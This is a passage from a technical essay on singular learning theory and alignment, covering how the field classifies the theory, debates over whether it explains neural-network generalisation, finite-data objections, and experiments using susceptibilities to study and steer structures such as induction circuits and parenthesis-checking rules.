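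Coefficient Giving is initially the only funder, and it confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The announcement does not mention SLT or divide the money among research areas. The grant is good evidence that a major funder believes in the portfolio and the people, but it shows almost nothing about which of the theories in the portfolio is foundational.

### Where other people put the theory

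Iliad, which describes itself as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, runs the conferences that bring these researchers together. The first, ILIAD, was held in 2024. Iliad called its theme "ecumenical" in the announcement and set the goal of finding "the True Names of AI alignment", in Wentworth's sense of the term. Hoogland led a track on SLT, defined in the programme as the modern theory of Bayesian learning. A separate track on agent foundations covered how agents "reason, cooperate, believe and desire". Wentworth led another track called "How It All Fits Together", which suggests that the organisers thought the connections between these approaches still needed work.

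The second conference, ODYSSEY, took place in Berkeley in August 2025. Iliad (2025) described it as a meeting to build scientific foundations for alignment, and the confirmed attendees included Garrabrant and Murfet. Iliad expected 150 to 200 people at the third, in August 2026. Both announcements list SLT and agent foundations side by side as separate topics.

Iliad also teaches the subject in a month-long course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and has released the materials (Iliad, 2026). SLT is the sixth of the course's 20 one-day modules, in a cluster called "Learning", which covers what a rigorous understanding of deep learning would look like. Agent foundations is the fifteenth, in a cluster called "Agency", which covers AI systems that act on long-term goals. A separate cluster on interpretability comes between them.

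These programmes grew out of a residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025) describes a six-week programme for researchers in mathematics, physics and related fields who wanted to advance mathematical approaches to alignment. That description fits SLT and agent foundations equally well, because it is about method. PIBBSS's new name is also broad, since one can study intelligence in something that is not an agent.

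Government funders divide the field differently. UK AISI's agenda mentions SLT under learning theory. The questions there include whether local learning coefficients could predict when a model's honesty is about to change, and whether susceptibilities (measures of how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data) could show what new training data would produce a desired change in behaviour. The same area includes work by Vanessa Kosoy, who wants a mathematical theory of agents that learn. CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement* (2025), a Canadian call for proposals with a similar agenda, lists eleven areas, with headings for learning theory, interpretability, and economic and game theory, but none for agent foundations.

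*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, Arb Research's annual survey, puts SLT under interpretability, in the category "learning dynamics and developmental interpretability", and agent foundations under theory. An earlier review in the series made a similar split, with the science of deep learning under "understand existing models" and agency under "theory".

*“Foundations of Intelligent Systems” not “Agent Foundations”* proposes the widest grouping. It would replace the name "agent foundations" with "foundations of intelligent systems", and it gives ten examples of what the new name would cover. These include *Embedded Agency*, MIRI's work on highly reliable agents, ambitious interpretability, and "other science of deep learning approaches". The list does not name SLT, but the last of these would include it.

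| Grouping | Place of SLT | Place of agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Learning theory | Game theory |
| Iliad, conferences | Its own topic | Its own topic |
| Iliad, course | Learning | Agency |
| *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* | Mathematical approaches, undivided | Mathematical approaches, undivided |
| UK AISI and CIFAR | Learning theory | No heading of its own |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | Interpretability | Theory |
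| *“Foundations of Intelligent Systems” not “Agent Foundations”* | Science of deep learning, by implication | On the same list |

### How much the groupings prove

SLT is not a branch of agent foundations in any of these schemes. People who sort the work by subject mostly group SLT with theories of learning, and the two fields share a category only when it is as broad as "mathematical" or "intelligent systems".

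The survey's classification of SLT under interpretability is less informative than it looks. The survey defines "theory" as a principled scientific understanding that helps people understand and control AI systems, and SLT's supporters would describe their aim in almost the same words. The reviewers probably went by what SLT researchers had published, which was mostly tools for detecting changes inside networks. They say they spent only about two hours on each entry, that they are not specialists in most of them, and that the interpretability section "isn't very conceptually clean". Hoogland presents SLT as a theory with applications to both interpretability and alignment, which would make it a foundation for the survey's categories rather than an entry in one of them.

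A shared venue is even weaker evidence that two topics are related. Jess Riedel said that the organisers of Iliad's conference proceedings ask whether a topic is worth studying and whether another venue could review it substantially better. Two unrelated papers can both pass that test. For its 2026 programmes, Iliad selects applicants on "estimated mathematical strength". A university mathematics department hires number theorists and people who model ocean currents on much the same basis, even though modelling ocean currents is not part of number theory.

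The overlap also depends on a few people. Gietelink Oldenziel, who first asked Murfet what SLT could do for alignment, has posted announcements of Timaeus, ILIAD, ODYSSEY and a 2025 conference on agent foundations. When one person helps to organise for both groups, their members will naturally meet, even if the theories have no connection.

Better evidence would be a result from one theory that is useful in another, and the course materials contain something like this for SLT and neighbouring theories. One module teaches influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if a particular training example counted for more. The classical method assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, and SLT helps to explain where the method fails in neural networks by describing the degeneracies that break this assumption.

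The course's link from learning to agency is looser. The learning cluster includes Solomonoff's ideal learner, and the agency cluster then covers AIXI, an ideal agent that averages over possible environments in a similar Bayesian way and also chooses actions to earn reward. SLT is also a theory of Bayesian learning, so it has some common ground with AIXI. This doesn't extend to AIXI's goal, because AIXI receives its reward from outside.

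### Whether a broad label loses the older questions

Critics can object that a broad label makes it hard to notice when work on part of a field has stopped. For example, a funder who counts papers in "foundational alignment research" would record the same annual total for ten papers on learning and none on goals as for five of each.

One sign of the problem is that agent foundations has no heading in CIFAR's list of eleven. Another is that Resolution puts it under game theory, which normally starts from players who already have options and preferences. Game theory suits questions about decisions and cooperation. It has much less to do with questions that arise before anyone can write down a table of payoffs, such as how an agent could reason about mathematics it has not finished working out, or what would count as diamond once the agent had changed its mind about physics.

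Alignment Journal, a new journal that Iliad is helping to set up, faces the same choice. It plans to begin with foundational research, and its scope includes both the theory of agents and the "learning theoretic properties of AI models". When its founders announced it, one reader asked whether it would accept very abstract philosophy, arguing that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical. The journal called this "a big question" and invited people to make the case by compiling a list of suitable papers. That was fair, but it left the burden of proof with the people asking the older questions.

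Resolution's reliance on automation could also draw money away from agent foundations. The founders want AI systems to do much of the research, and they value theory partly because proofs help expose false progress. They also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. Agent foundations consists largely of looking for definitions. If automation speeds up the other areas first, a manager who follows visible results will tend to move money to them, even if nobody decides to drop agent foundations.

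Supporters of the middle position reply that the older questions may advance faster alongside other approaches. Resolution expects that some deep ideas from agendas such as agent foundations can be useful with existing language models when combined with scalable oversight. This is plausible, but using those agendas' ideas is different from answering their questions.

Resolution has a better example of the benefits of contact. Research on heuristic arguments, which aims to explain mechanistically what a model has learned, has produced conjectures that researchers elsewhere in complexity theory might be able to settle. SLT and agent foundations could have a similar exchange. UK AISI's agenda includes the question of whether training has different phases in which a model contains optimisers with different objectives, or contains none. An SLT researcher might find the phases but would need a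 definition of an objective to say what was in them. An agent foundations researcher who proposed a definition would have trained networks to test it on, which is rare in that field, and would quickly learn if it gave absurd answers. The founders argue that such exchanges must be frequent, because if separate organisations share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, there will be time for only a handful.

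The reply is stronger because agent foundations researchers had to look for their own funding after MIRI's withdrawal, so a place in a well-funded portfolio is worth having. Resolution is too new to show whether a broad organisation will sustain work on the older questions or obscure them. Contact between agent foundations and SLT researchers helps only if somebody has the job of asking what a goal is. It would be a good sign if work on agent foundations produced problems that SLT researchers then tried to solve, and a bad one if it mostly supplied ideas for oversight methods that other people had already chosen.

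## Whether the theory explains generalisation

The middle position gives SLT the job of explaining how networks learn and how they behave on new inputs. If SLT can't do that, it isn't yet an explanatory foundation for alignment, whatever one thinks about agents. Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that it can't. He had worked on generalisation and attended a workshop on SLT before writing the post.

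His puzzle concerns a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. It usually classifies new digits well, whereas a polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points should by default do badly on new ones. Redundant parameters don't explain the difference. Researchers can keep the correct labels on the training images, put random labels on the test images, and often still train the network to fit both sets. So the network can represent functions that fit the training data but misclassify the test images, and these far outnumber the functions that classify both correctly. Training must somehow favour the functions that generalise, and such a bias towards some functions over others that fit the data equally well is called an *inductive bias*.

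Classical learning theory guarantees good results only with a lot of data. A classifier with VC dimension $d$ (a standard measure of how many different labellings a model can fit) needs roughly $d/\epsilon^2$ examples to get within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable error. If $d$ were 500,000 and $\epsilon$ were 0.01, that would be 5 billion examples. Skalse asks why 50,000 examples are enough.

### A model that prefers the wrong function

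As Skalse reads it, the SLT answer is that the posterior favours regions with a low learning coefficient $\lambda$, that these regions have few effective parameters and therefore contain simple functions, and that simple functions generalise. He rejects the step from a low $\lambda$ to a simple function. His counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four:

$$f(x) = \theta_1\theta_2\theta_3\theta_4\theta_5 + \theta_6\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\,x + \theta_{10}\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\,x^2 + \theta_{13}\theta_{14}\,x^3 + \theta_{15}\,x^4$$

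(He first gave the constant term one parameter and $x^4$ five. He agreed that this was the wrong way around when a commenter pointed out that it favoured the constant.)

If the only data point is $y = 1$ at $x = 1$, then $f(x) = 1$ and $f(x) = x^4$ both fit it. Most people would call the constant function simpler. Setting $\theta_{15}$ to 1 and every other parameter to 0 gives $x^4$, and any one of the other 14 parameters can then vary without changing the function. Setting the first five parameters to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the constant. In that case $\theta_{15}$ can't vary without changing the function, and there are only 13 free directions: nine single parameters, and four ways to change the first five while keeping their product at 1. Skalse concludes that $x^4$ has the lower learning coefficient and that the model is biased towards it.

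Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which solution had the lower learning coefficient, $\lambda$. His caution was justified, because the two are equal. When either function is the target and there are enough different inputs to determine all five polynomial coefficients, the loss behaves like a sum of five squares, one for the error in each coefficient. A squared product such as $(\theta_1\theta_2\theta_3\theta_4\theta_5)^2$ contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$, just as a single squared parameter does, so $\lambda = 5/2$ for both functions. They differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant. The higher multiplicity gives $x^4$ more volume, but the advantage grows only as the fourth power of a logarithm.

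A small repair produces the result Skalse wanted. Replace each product of separate parameters by a power of one parameter:

$$f(x) = a^5 + b^4x + c^3x^2 + d^2x^3 + e\,x^4$$

If the target is $x^4$, the loss behaves like $a^{10} + b^8 + c^6 + d^4 + (e-1)^2$, and

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 1.14$$

If the target is the constant 1, the contribution from $a$ rises from 1/10 to 1/2 and the total is about 1.54. At a tolerance of one in 10,000, the region around $x^4$ is about 40 times as large as the region around the constant 1, ignoring constants. The repaired model has an analytic loss and is singular, so the theory applies to it. Like the earlier model with the lookup table, it is biased towards the more complicated function. Skalse's general claim is therefore correct, although his own example doesn't quite establish it.

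Skalse argues that SLT can't explain which functions a network will tend to learn, because it abstracts away from the two things that determine a Bayesian learner's inductive bias. These are the prior and the *parameter-function map*, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the parameters.

*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, which someone else posted for him, objects that the learning coefficient depends on the data source, the prior and the map together. The polynomial example works only because $\lambda$ depends on its odd map. Foré also calls Watanabe's $\lambda/n$ formula for a Bayesian learner's expected error a very satisfying answer about generalisation.

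Both have a point. Anyone who knows the map can in principle calculate $\lambda$ and use it to predict generalisation. But Watanabe's theorem holds for bad maps as well as good ones, so it can't explain what makes the maps of neural networks good. Skalse calls the result a "Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good performance relative to assumptions already built into the learner. The phrase is harsh on the theorem, but it is a fair reply to anyone who hoped the theorem would explain why those assumptions suit the real world.

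### Murfet's two questions

Murfet separated two questions about generalisation. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data points can generalise at all, when classical criteria penalise it for every parameter. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about.

He thought SLT came close to settling how generalisation is possible, because its complexity penalty doesn't count parameters. Some questions remained open, including whether the infinite-data limit is a good guide and how the Bayesian posterior relates to ordinary training, but he no longer found generalisation mysterious. Skalse didn't find it very mysterious either, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some probability to every computable model.

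Murfet granted that SLT had no deep answer to why neural networks generalise in practice. An answer would have to include something specific to neural networks, and there were few results of that kind: old ones on networks with tanh units, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's forthcoming work on deep linear networks, whose learning coefficient stays bounded as the number of layers goes to infinity. Nobody could say what separates neural networks from singular models in general, or what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better.

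Murfet still claimed some progress. Watanabe's theory gives the average error of a setting drawn at random from the posterior as approximately

$$G(n) \approx L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n}$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the loss of the best solution and $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much predictions vary across the posterior. The question of why networks generalise then becomes why $L_0$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are low for networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction was relevant and non-trivial, but thought that studying the parameter-function map directly would get further.

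The two also discussed how supporters had presented the theory. Hoogland's introduction, "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick", equated complex singularities with simpler functions, and simpler functions with better generalisation. A post by Liam Carroll was titled "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor". Murfet defended most of the content of both, but he had met people who believed that SLT had solved the harder question, and he accepted the criticism of the messaging. He saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, "not in explaining the 'generalisation puzzle'", though he thought this understanding might eventually shed light on generalisation too.

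Skalse also conceded that his polynomial was artificial and cherry-picked, and that a low $\lambda$ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. He expected SLT to be useful for studying abrupt changes in training.

Supporters' strongest arguments are for that correlation. One commenter described a ReLU network that draws a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them disappears, and the hidden bend can slide without changing the function until it reaches the next bend. A simpler function therefore leaves the parameters more freedom. Another commenter imagined data that come from a network with three hidden units, and a learner with four. The spare unit can be switched off in several ways, and the solutions can vary continuously in ways they could not if the data needed all four units. So $\lambda$ is lower for data that a small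 network could generate.

Skalse answered that the first argument depends on the parameterisation. He thought the second could probably be turned into a proof, but that it needs the further assumption that small networks are a good match for whatever generates real data. Together, these arguments explain how networks could come to prefer functions that a small network can compute. They don't explain why so many real-world problems can be solved by such functions, and no theory of learning could settle that alone, because it is partly a question about the world.

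### Simplicity without the geometry

If the parameter-function map explains generalisation, alignment researchers may not need Watanabe's mathematics. *My impression of singular learning theory* sets out a version of this explanation that needs only counting. Computers store weights with finite precision, so a network has a finite number of settings. If one setting in a thousand computes a certain function, the complexity of that function is the logarithm of a thousand. A learner that samples settings according to their loss will favour functions that fit well and that many settings compute.

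One commenter replied that this idea goes back to the 1990s, with "no algebraic geometry required". The commenter thought SLT's distinctive contribution was the claim that the posterior gathers around the most singular points as data increase, and doubted that this would apply to real networks. The post's author added that if the smooth, infinitely fine structure of the loss were essential, generalisation should have got worse as developers moved to less precise number formats, and it had not.

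The replies showed some differences between SLT and the counting version. In the small model that predicts $w_1w_2x$, when the right answer is always zero, the settings (0, 0) and (0, 1) compute the same function, so the counting version gives them the same complexity. SLT gives the origin more weight because more near-optimal settings surround it. This could matter if training stops early. An error of 0.01 in each weight turns (0, 1) into a model that predicts $0.0101x$, but turns the origin into one that predicts $0.0001x$. The author answered, correctly, that the counting version gives the same result if it also groups nearly identical functions together, but it then has to include the near-optimal volumes that SLT studies.

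Zach Furman explains that the continuous theory needs heavier tools because the usual curvature formula fails where curvatures are zero. He recalls that often around 90% of the curvatures in real models are zero. Murfet makes the related argument in his AXRP interview that anyone who wants a thorough Bayesian account of neural networks has to prove theorems at SLT's level of generality.

The critics are therefore right that the basic idea is unoriginal, but the theorems are new. The critics also lack a complete explanation of generalisation. Skalse proposes that, for neural networks, the share of parameter settings that compute a function falls exponentially with the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. On this view, training acts roughly like drawing a random setting from those that fit the data.

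A commenter showed that half of this holds for almost any model. Suppose a function takes up a share $P(f)$ of the parameter space. Someone who knows the map can single out the function in about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits, by halving the space again and again. If the map itself is easy to describe, it follows that

$$P(f) \leq 2^{-K(f) + \text{constant}}$$

where $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity. So no simple map can give a complex function a large share. This applies to polynomials as much as to networks, and it sets only an upper limit. A map could still give tiny shares to many simple and useful functions. What needs explaining is why neural networks apparently do this less than other models, and the commenter pointed out that neither Skalse's account nor SLT explains it. Skalse can cite experiments in which networks favour simple functions, but he admits that these don't identify which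 measure of complexity networks minimise.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

Critics have often objected that SLT describes Bayesian learning, while developers use gradient descent. Skalse does not make this objection, because he thinks experiments show that gradient descent is quite similar to Bayesian sampling. His own explanation relies on the same similarity. Murfet thought the two probably differed more than Skalse did.

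The counting post claims that stochastic gradient descent, run for long enough, visits each parameter setting with a probability that falls exponentially with its loss. This holds for Langevin dynamics, where the noise is equally strong in every direction. But the noise in ordinary training comes from the random choice of examples, and it is stronger in some directions than others and nearly vanishes at settings that fit every example. Training also stops long before a network could visit more than a tiny part of its parameter space.

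A commenter on Skalse's post pointed out that some networks trained on modular addition (the clock arithmetic described earlier) learn a general method, while others memorise the answers. The commenter thought nobody could explain this without treating gradient descent and Bayesian sampling as very different. Skalse replied that memorising solutions also have some posterior weight, so a sampler would find them some of the time. He asked whether real training finds them much more often than their posterior weight predicts, and nobody in the thread answered. Until someone measures this in networks of useful size, the similarity between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling is a working hypothesis with some experimental support. Skalse's account and SLT share this weakness, so it gives no reason to prefer his account.

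### When data are finite

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the Bayesian framework but objects to relying on the large-data limit. For any fixed network, SLT becomes exact with enough data. But large networks have many parameters, and in the worst case the amount of data needed grows exponentially with some power of the parameter count. He calls the argument that SLT is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models.

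He adds that exact singularities are fragile. Take a model with a single parameter $w$ and excess loss $w^4$, so that $\lambda = 1/4$. Suppose a slight mismatch between the model and the data adds $0.0001w^2$. However small this term is, it dominates close enough to zero, so $\lambda$ jumps to 1/2, the value for an ordinary quadratic minimum. The change becomes visible only when the excess loss is below about $10^{-8}$, which takes roughly 100 million examples. With a million examples the learner still behaves as if $\lambda$ were 1/4, so the idealised singular model gives the right value at that scale and the exact theorem does not.

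SLT's supporters could accept that if there were always an idealised model to use. Vaintrob thinks that in high dimensions there often isn't, and he gives two cases. One is writing a large matrix as a product of two others, which resembles a common method of fine-tuning. SLT makes a sharp prediction if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real weight matrices the values fall off gradually, roughly as a power of their rank in order of size. With an exponent of 0.4, the first is 1, the tenth about 0.4, the hundredth 0.16 and the thousandth 0.06, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat them as zero. Vaintrob says that choosing a cutoff anyway gives the wrong free energy, and even the wrong rate of growth, though he leaves out much of the mathematics.

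The other case also concerns modular addition. Researchers using mean field theory, a method from physics for systems with very many interacting parts, found that to a first approximation each unit's weights are a random sample from a fixed distribution. The resulting free energy does not depend on the region around any singularity. Its leading term is a numerical integral and is not rational, whereas Watanabe's $\lambda$ always is.

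*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* makes the same objection using a small network for which the SLT limit is supposed to be known. The network has one input, 128 tanh units and 256 weights, and must learn to output zero. The post gives $\lambda$ as 64. At realistic amounts of data the measured coefficient is much lower, because most of the ways the output could differ from zero are too faint to detect. More become detectable as data accumulate, and the post estimates that the measured coefficient grows with the square of $\log n$. A sampling experiment agreed with this, though the post warns that such measurements are delicate. On this estimate, the coefficient would reach 64 only with an astronomical amount of data.

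The value of 64 appears to be wrong. Ben Gerraty, a PhD student in Melbourne who works on SLT, made this criticism of what seems to be the same example, saying that the true coefficient is much lower. A rough count of volume supports him. The figure of 64 comes from making all 128 input weights tiny. Let them instead be merely smaller than $\epsilon^{1/46}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The output contains only odd powers of the input, and those from the 23rd upwards are then too small to matter. The output weights have to cancel the other eleven. The small input weights contribute 128/46 to the exponent, and the cancellations contribute

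$$\frac{11}{2} - \frac{1 + 3 + \cdots + 21}{46} = \frac{132}{46}$$

so $\lambda$ is at most 260/46, or about 5.7. If the measured coefficient really grows with the square of $\log n$, reaching 5.7 takes only about 30% as many digits of data as reaching 64. A requirement of $10^{30}$ examples would become one of about $10^9$, and developers already train language models on more text than that.

The correction removes only the most dramatic version of the objection. Gerraty was willing to accept, without doing the maths, a revised argument in which $\lambda$ still grows with the width of the network, but he denied that this is typical. For some two-layer networks, including certain linear ones with a softmax output (which turns scores into probabilities) and certain ReLU ones, $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the width, and the lower bound on the amount of data need not grow with the width either.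 How soon the theory becomes accurate seems to depend on the network and the task, which is roughly what Murfet told Skalse in 2023. He said that whether the limit was valid was an empirical question, that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in small experiments with little data, and that nobody yet knew about language models.

Vaintrob's criticism of the experiments is more damaging to SLT as a foundation. He admires much of what Timaeus has measured, but says that none of it depends on singularities. The estimated LLC measures how much volume lies near a trained network at some finite tolerance. It is similar to a heat capacity in physics, and it is meaningful whether or not a singularity produces that volume. He thinks the experiments support a thermodynamic picture of learning, in which free energy and volume matter and SLT is a special case. He compares SLT to the harmonic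 oscillator, an idealised spring that physicists use to understand many systems that aren't springs. *Learning zero* offers a more hopeful view of the geometry, suggesting that singularities may act like symmetries in physics, which often reveal important structure without accounting for most of a system's behaviour.

This matters less to a developer who wants a useful instrument than to someone deciding what the field's basic theory is, because a measurement can be sound even if its usual explanation is wrong. But if Vaintrob is right, Watanabe's theorems about singularities can't guarantee that the measurements mean the same thing in larger models, and any such guarantee will have to come from another theory.

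### Complexity and compression

The best recent answer to the critics relates the learning coefficient to how far a model can be compressed. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the minimum description length principle, under which the best account of some data is the one that lets you transmit the data in the shortest message. The message consists of a description of a model, followed by the data encoded using that model. A more precise description makes the first part longer and the second part shorter.

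Earlier versions of this theory assumed regular models. Urdshals and colleagues divide the possible distributions into a finite grid, fine enough that neighbouring grid points are barely distinguishable with $n$ examples. They give each grid point a code whose length is minus the logarithm of its share of the parameter space, so a solution that takes up more volume gets a shorter code. Finally they compare the whole message with one from a sender who knows the true source. The excess length is

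$$R_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded remainder}$$

which has the same complexity terms as the free energy. With a million examples, each unit of $\lambda$ costs about 20 bits. A regular model with a million parameters has $\lambda = 500{,}000$ and needs about 10 million bits, while a singular one of the same size with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ needs about 20,000. The proof assumes independent examples and a model that can reproduce the source exactly.

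Urdshals and colleagues then tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. They compressed models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, using methods such as quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits), and recorded how far each could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated LLCs were generally harder to compress. For quantisation, the relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training. Since nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large transformer, this is a valuable independent check that the estimates reflect a real property of the models.

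It answers some of the critics better than others. The charge that a low $\lambda$ has nothing to do with simplicity is hard to maintain for language models, at least if simplicity means needing less information in the weights. But Skalse had already said he expected such a correlation, and the theorem doesn't address his main argument, because the code lengths are relative to the model. In the repaired polynomial, $x^4$ would get the shorter code. The results don't decide between SLT and Vaintrob's reading either. Compressing a model until its loss rises by a fixed amount probes the volume around it at a finite tolerance, and a thermodynamic account would predict the same correlation whether or not there is an exact singularity nearby.

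Murfet's harder question remains the most open. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that a good measure of complexity could help predict behaviour on unfamiliar data by distinguishing networks that have memorised their training data from those that have found a general solution. Nina Panickssery and Vaintrob found something like this in modular addition, where the estimated LLC tracks the description length of what a network has learned, whether it memorises or generalises. The Pythia results compare models' complexity with their compressibility, not with their performance on new inputs. A more direct test would take many networks that fit the same natural data equally well and check whether those with lower LLCs do better on unseen examples.

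## What experiments show about training and internal structure

SLT could be useful to alignment researchers even if it can't explain why networks generalise. For that, its measurements would have to change when an algorithm forms inside a real network, and ideally developers could use them to choose which algorithm forms. Most experiments on these two points come from Timaeus and people who work with it. The largest outside test found some agreement between the geometry and the algorithms, but it also raised doubts about how researchers take the measurements.

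### The first stages and the first heads

The early language-model experiments used a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It had two layers, each with eight attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the model's estimated LLC during training and used changes in the curve to divide learning into stages.

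A follow-up study estimated a *component-level LLC*. The sampler varies the parameters of one attention head and keeps the rest of the network fixed, so the estimate measures how tightly the data constrain that head. These estimates distinguished heads that researchers already knew had different roles.

For both results, the researchers took a finished training run and checked that the LLC was consistent with other evidence they already had about what the network was doing. Any new measure has to pass such a check, but passing it doesn't show that the measure would reveal structure nobody knew about.

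### Susceptibilities

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more detailed measurement called a *susceptibility*. The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is how strongly a material magnetises in a magnetic field. A network's susceptibility is how strongly one of its components responds to a small change in the data, such as giving more weight to one token (a word or piece of a word) in its context.

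The sampler again perturbs one component at a time. Up to a constant factor, the component's susceptibility to a token is

$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\text{rise in average loss},\ \text{loss on the token} - \text{average loss}\bigr)$$

where the covariance is taken over the sampled settings. Suppose the sampler tries two settings of a head. One raises the average loss by 0.1 and the loss on a certain token by 0.2, and the other raises them by 0.3 and 1.0. The second setting is worse overall and especially bad for this token, so giving the token more weight would move the posterior away from it. The average rise in loss would then fall, and the susceptibility is negative (−0.03 in this case). Researchers can calculate this from samples around the existing network, without retraining it on changed data.

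In the 3-million-parameter model, each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in these values, to see which heads respond together and to which tokens. *Structural Inference* reports that the analysis separates groups of heads with known functions. One pattern picks out the *induction circuit*, which continues phrases that have appeared before. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", a first-layer head has recorded which word came before "Lovelace", and a second-layer head uses that record to find the earlier phrase and predict "Lovelace".

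The induction signal is faint. Wang and Murfet report that the second principal component, which contains the induction pattern, accounts for about 2% of the variation in this model, compared with about 96% for the first. The second component also reflects the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, because other heads suppress the repeated phrase while the circuit promotes it.

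Gordon, Baker and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, in *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026). They grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities and found 510 interpretable groups, ranging from general features of language to quirks of the dataset. Of these, 50.8% matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M. The overlap is encouraging because autoencoders use a network's internal activity, while susceptibilities measure its sensitivity to data. The remaining groups could be structure that autoencoders miss or patterns that look meaningful but play little part in the model's computation, and the matching alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

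### Choosing data to produce a structure

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities in reverse. If $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities and $dh$ a small change in the weights on the data, the measured structure changes by about $\chi\,dh$. Someone who wants a particular change $d\mu$ can therefore solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce it:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

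Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which replaces division when $\chi$ is a matrix instead of a single number. This is a harder test of the theory than description, because retraining on the changed data can show that the prediction is wrong.

The first experiment targeted the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet used the second principal component to find the tokens most strongly linked to induction, then multiplied those tokens' weight in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models with each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, the models formed almost no induction heads. With 2 or 4, induction heads formed earlier and worked more strongly than in the unmodified models, and models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two.

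This result is in the predicted direction but isn't very surprising. Ignoring repeated phrases during training was bound to hinder a circuit for repeating phrases, so the experiment mostly confirms that the second component had picked out the right tokens. A simple rule that searched the text for repeated word pairs might have worked just as well. Removing the induction tokens also changed how the model responded to numbers, word endings and opening brackets, and gave it the highest loss of the four versions on ordinary text.

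Two smaller experiments did not use the equation. In a map that places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together, long runs of spaces form a protruding "fin". When the researchers replaced these runs with single spaces in the training data, the fin disappeared. When they added long runs of closing curly brackets, a new fin grew for brackets. These results show that susceptibilities respond to the training data, but they are weaker evidence about the network's algorithms. The researchers drew the map for the second experiment from the modified data, so it had many more runs of brackets to plot.

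The experiment most relevant to alignment is about parentheses. Another research group had trained transformers to judge whether strings of up to 40 parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an incorrect order, such as `))((`. A network could therefore score perfectly on the training data either by checking the nesting or by counting. This is a small-scale version of the CoinRun problem, and testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned.

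Wang and Murfet took three networks that checked nesting and three that counted, and measured the susceptibilities of both groups to 1,024 training strings. The strings that raised the LLC of the nesting solution much more than that of the counting solution were mostly "almost nested", meaning they are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, like `(())))`. They expected the opposite effect from "almost equal" strings, in which the counts differ by two and closing parentheses are ahead for more of the string. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives the network no direct information about which rule its developers want.

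The researchers then trained 100 new networks on the original data and on each of two enriched datasets. Accuracy near 1 on the omitted strings means that a network checks nesting, and accuracy near 0 means that it counts.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise the LLC of nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
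| More "almost equal" strings | Raise the LLC of counting | Fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" result is the best confirmed prediction in this line of work. The researchers predicted from training strings alone that nesting would become more complex and therefore less common, and all 100 networks learned to count. The other dataset was meant to make counting more complex. It instead made nesting simpler, which still moved the networks in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a method that assumes very small changes. The free energy formula depends only on the difference between the two LLCs, so it still predicts the right direction, but the susceptibility calculation incorrectly predicted how that difference would arise.

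The experiment tests the direction of the shift, not its size. When two solutions have equal loss, the formula implies that raising the learning coefficient of one by 1 divides its odds by $n$, the number of examples (here, 200,000 strings). If about three in ten networks learned nesting from the original data, and training sampled from the posterior, the two coefficients would have to be within about 0.07 of each other, ignoring the smaller terms. Such a near-tie is possible, but it is at least as likely that the random starting point and the order of the data determine the outcome of many individual runs in ways the posterior doesn't describe.

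In practice, the method also works only when researchers already know which solutions they have to tell apart, as does the simple fix for CoinRun. To find the useful strings, the researchers needed networks that had already learned each rule, and they used the omitted strings to identify which rule each network had learned.

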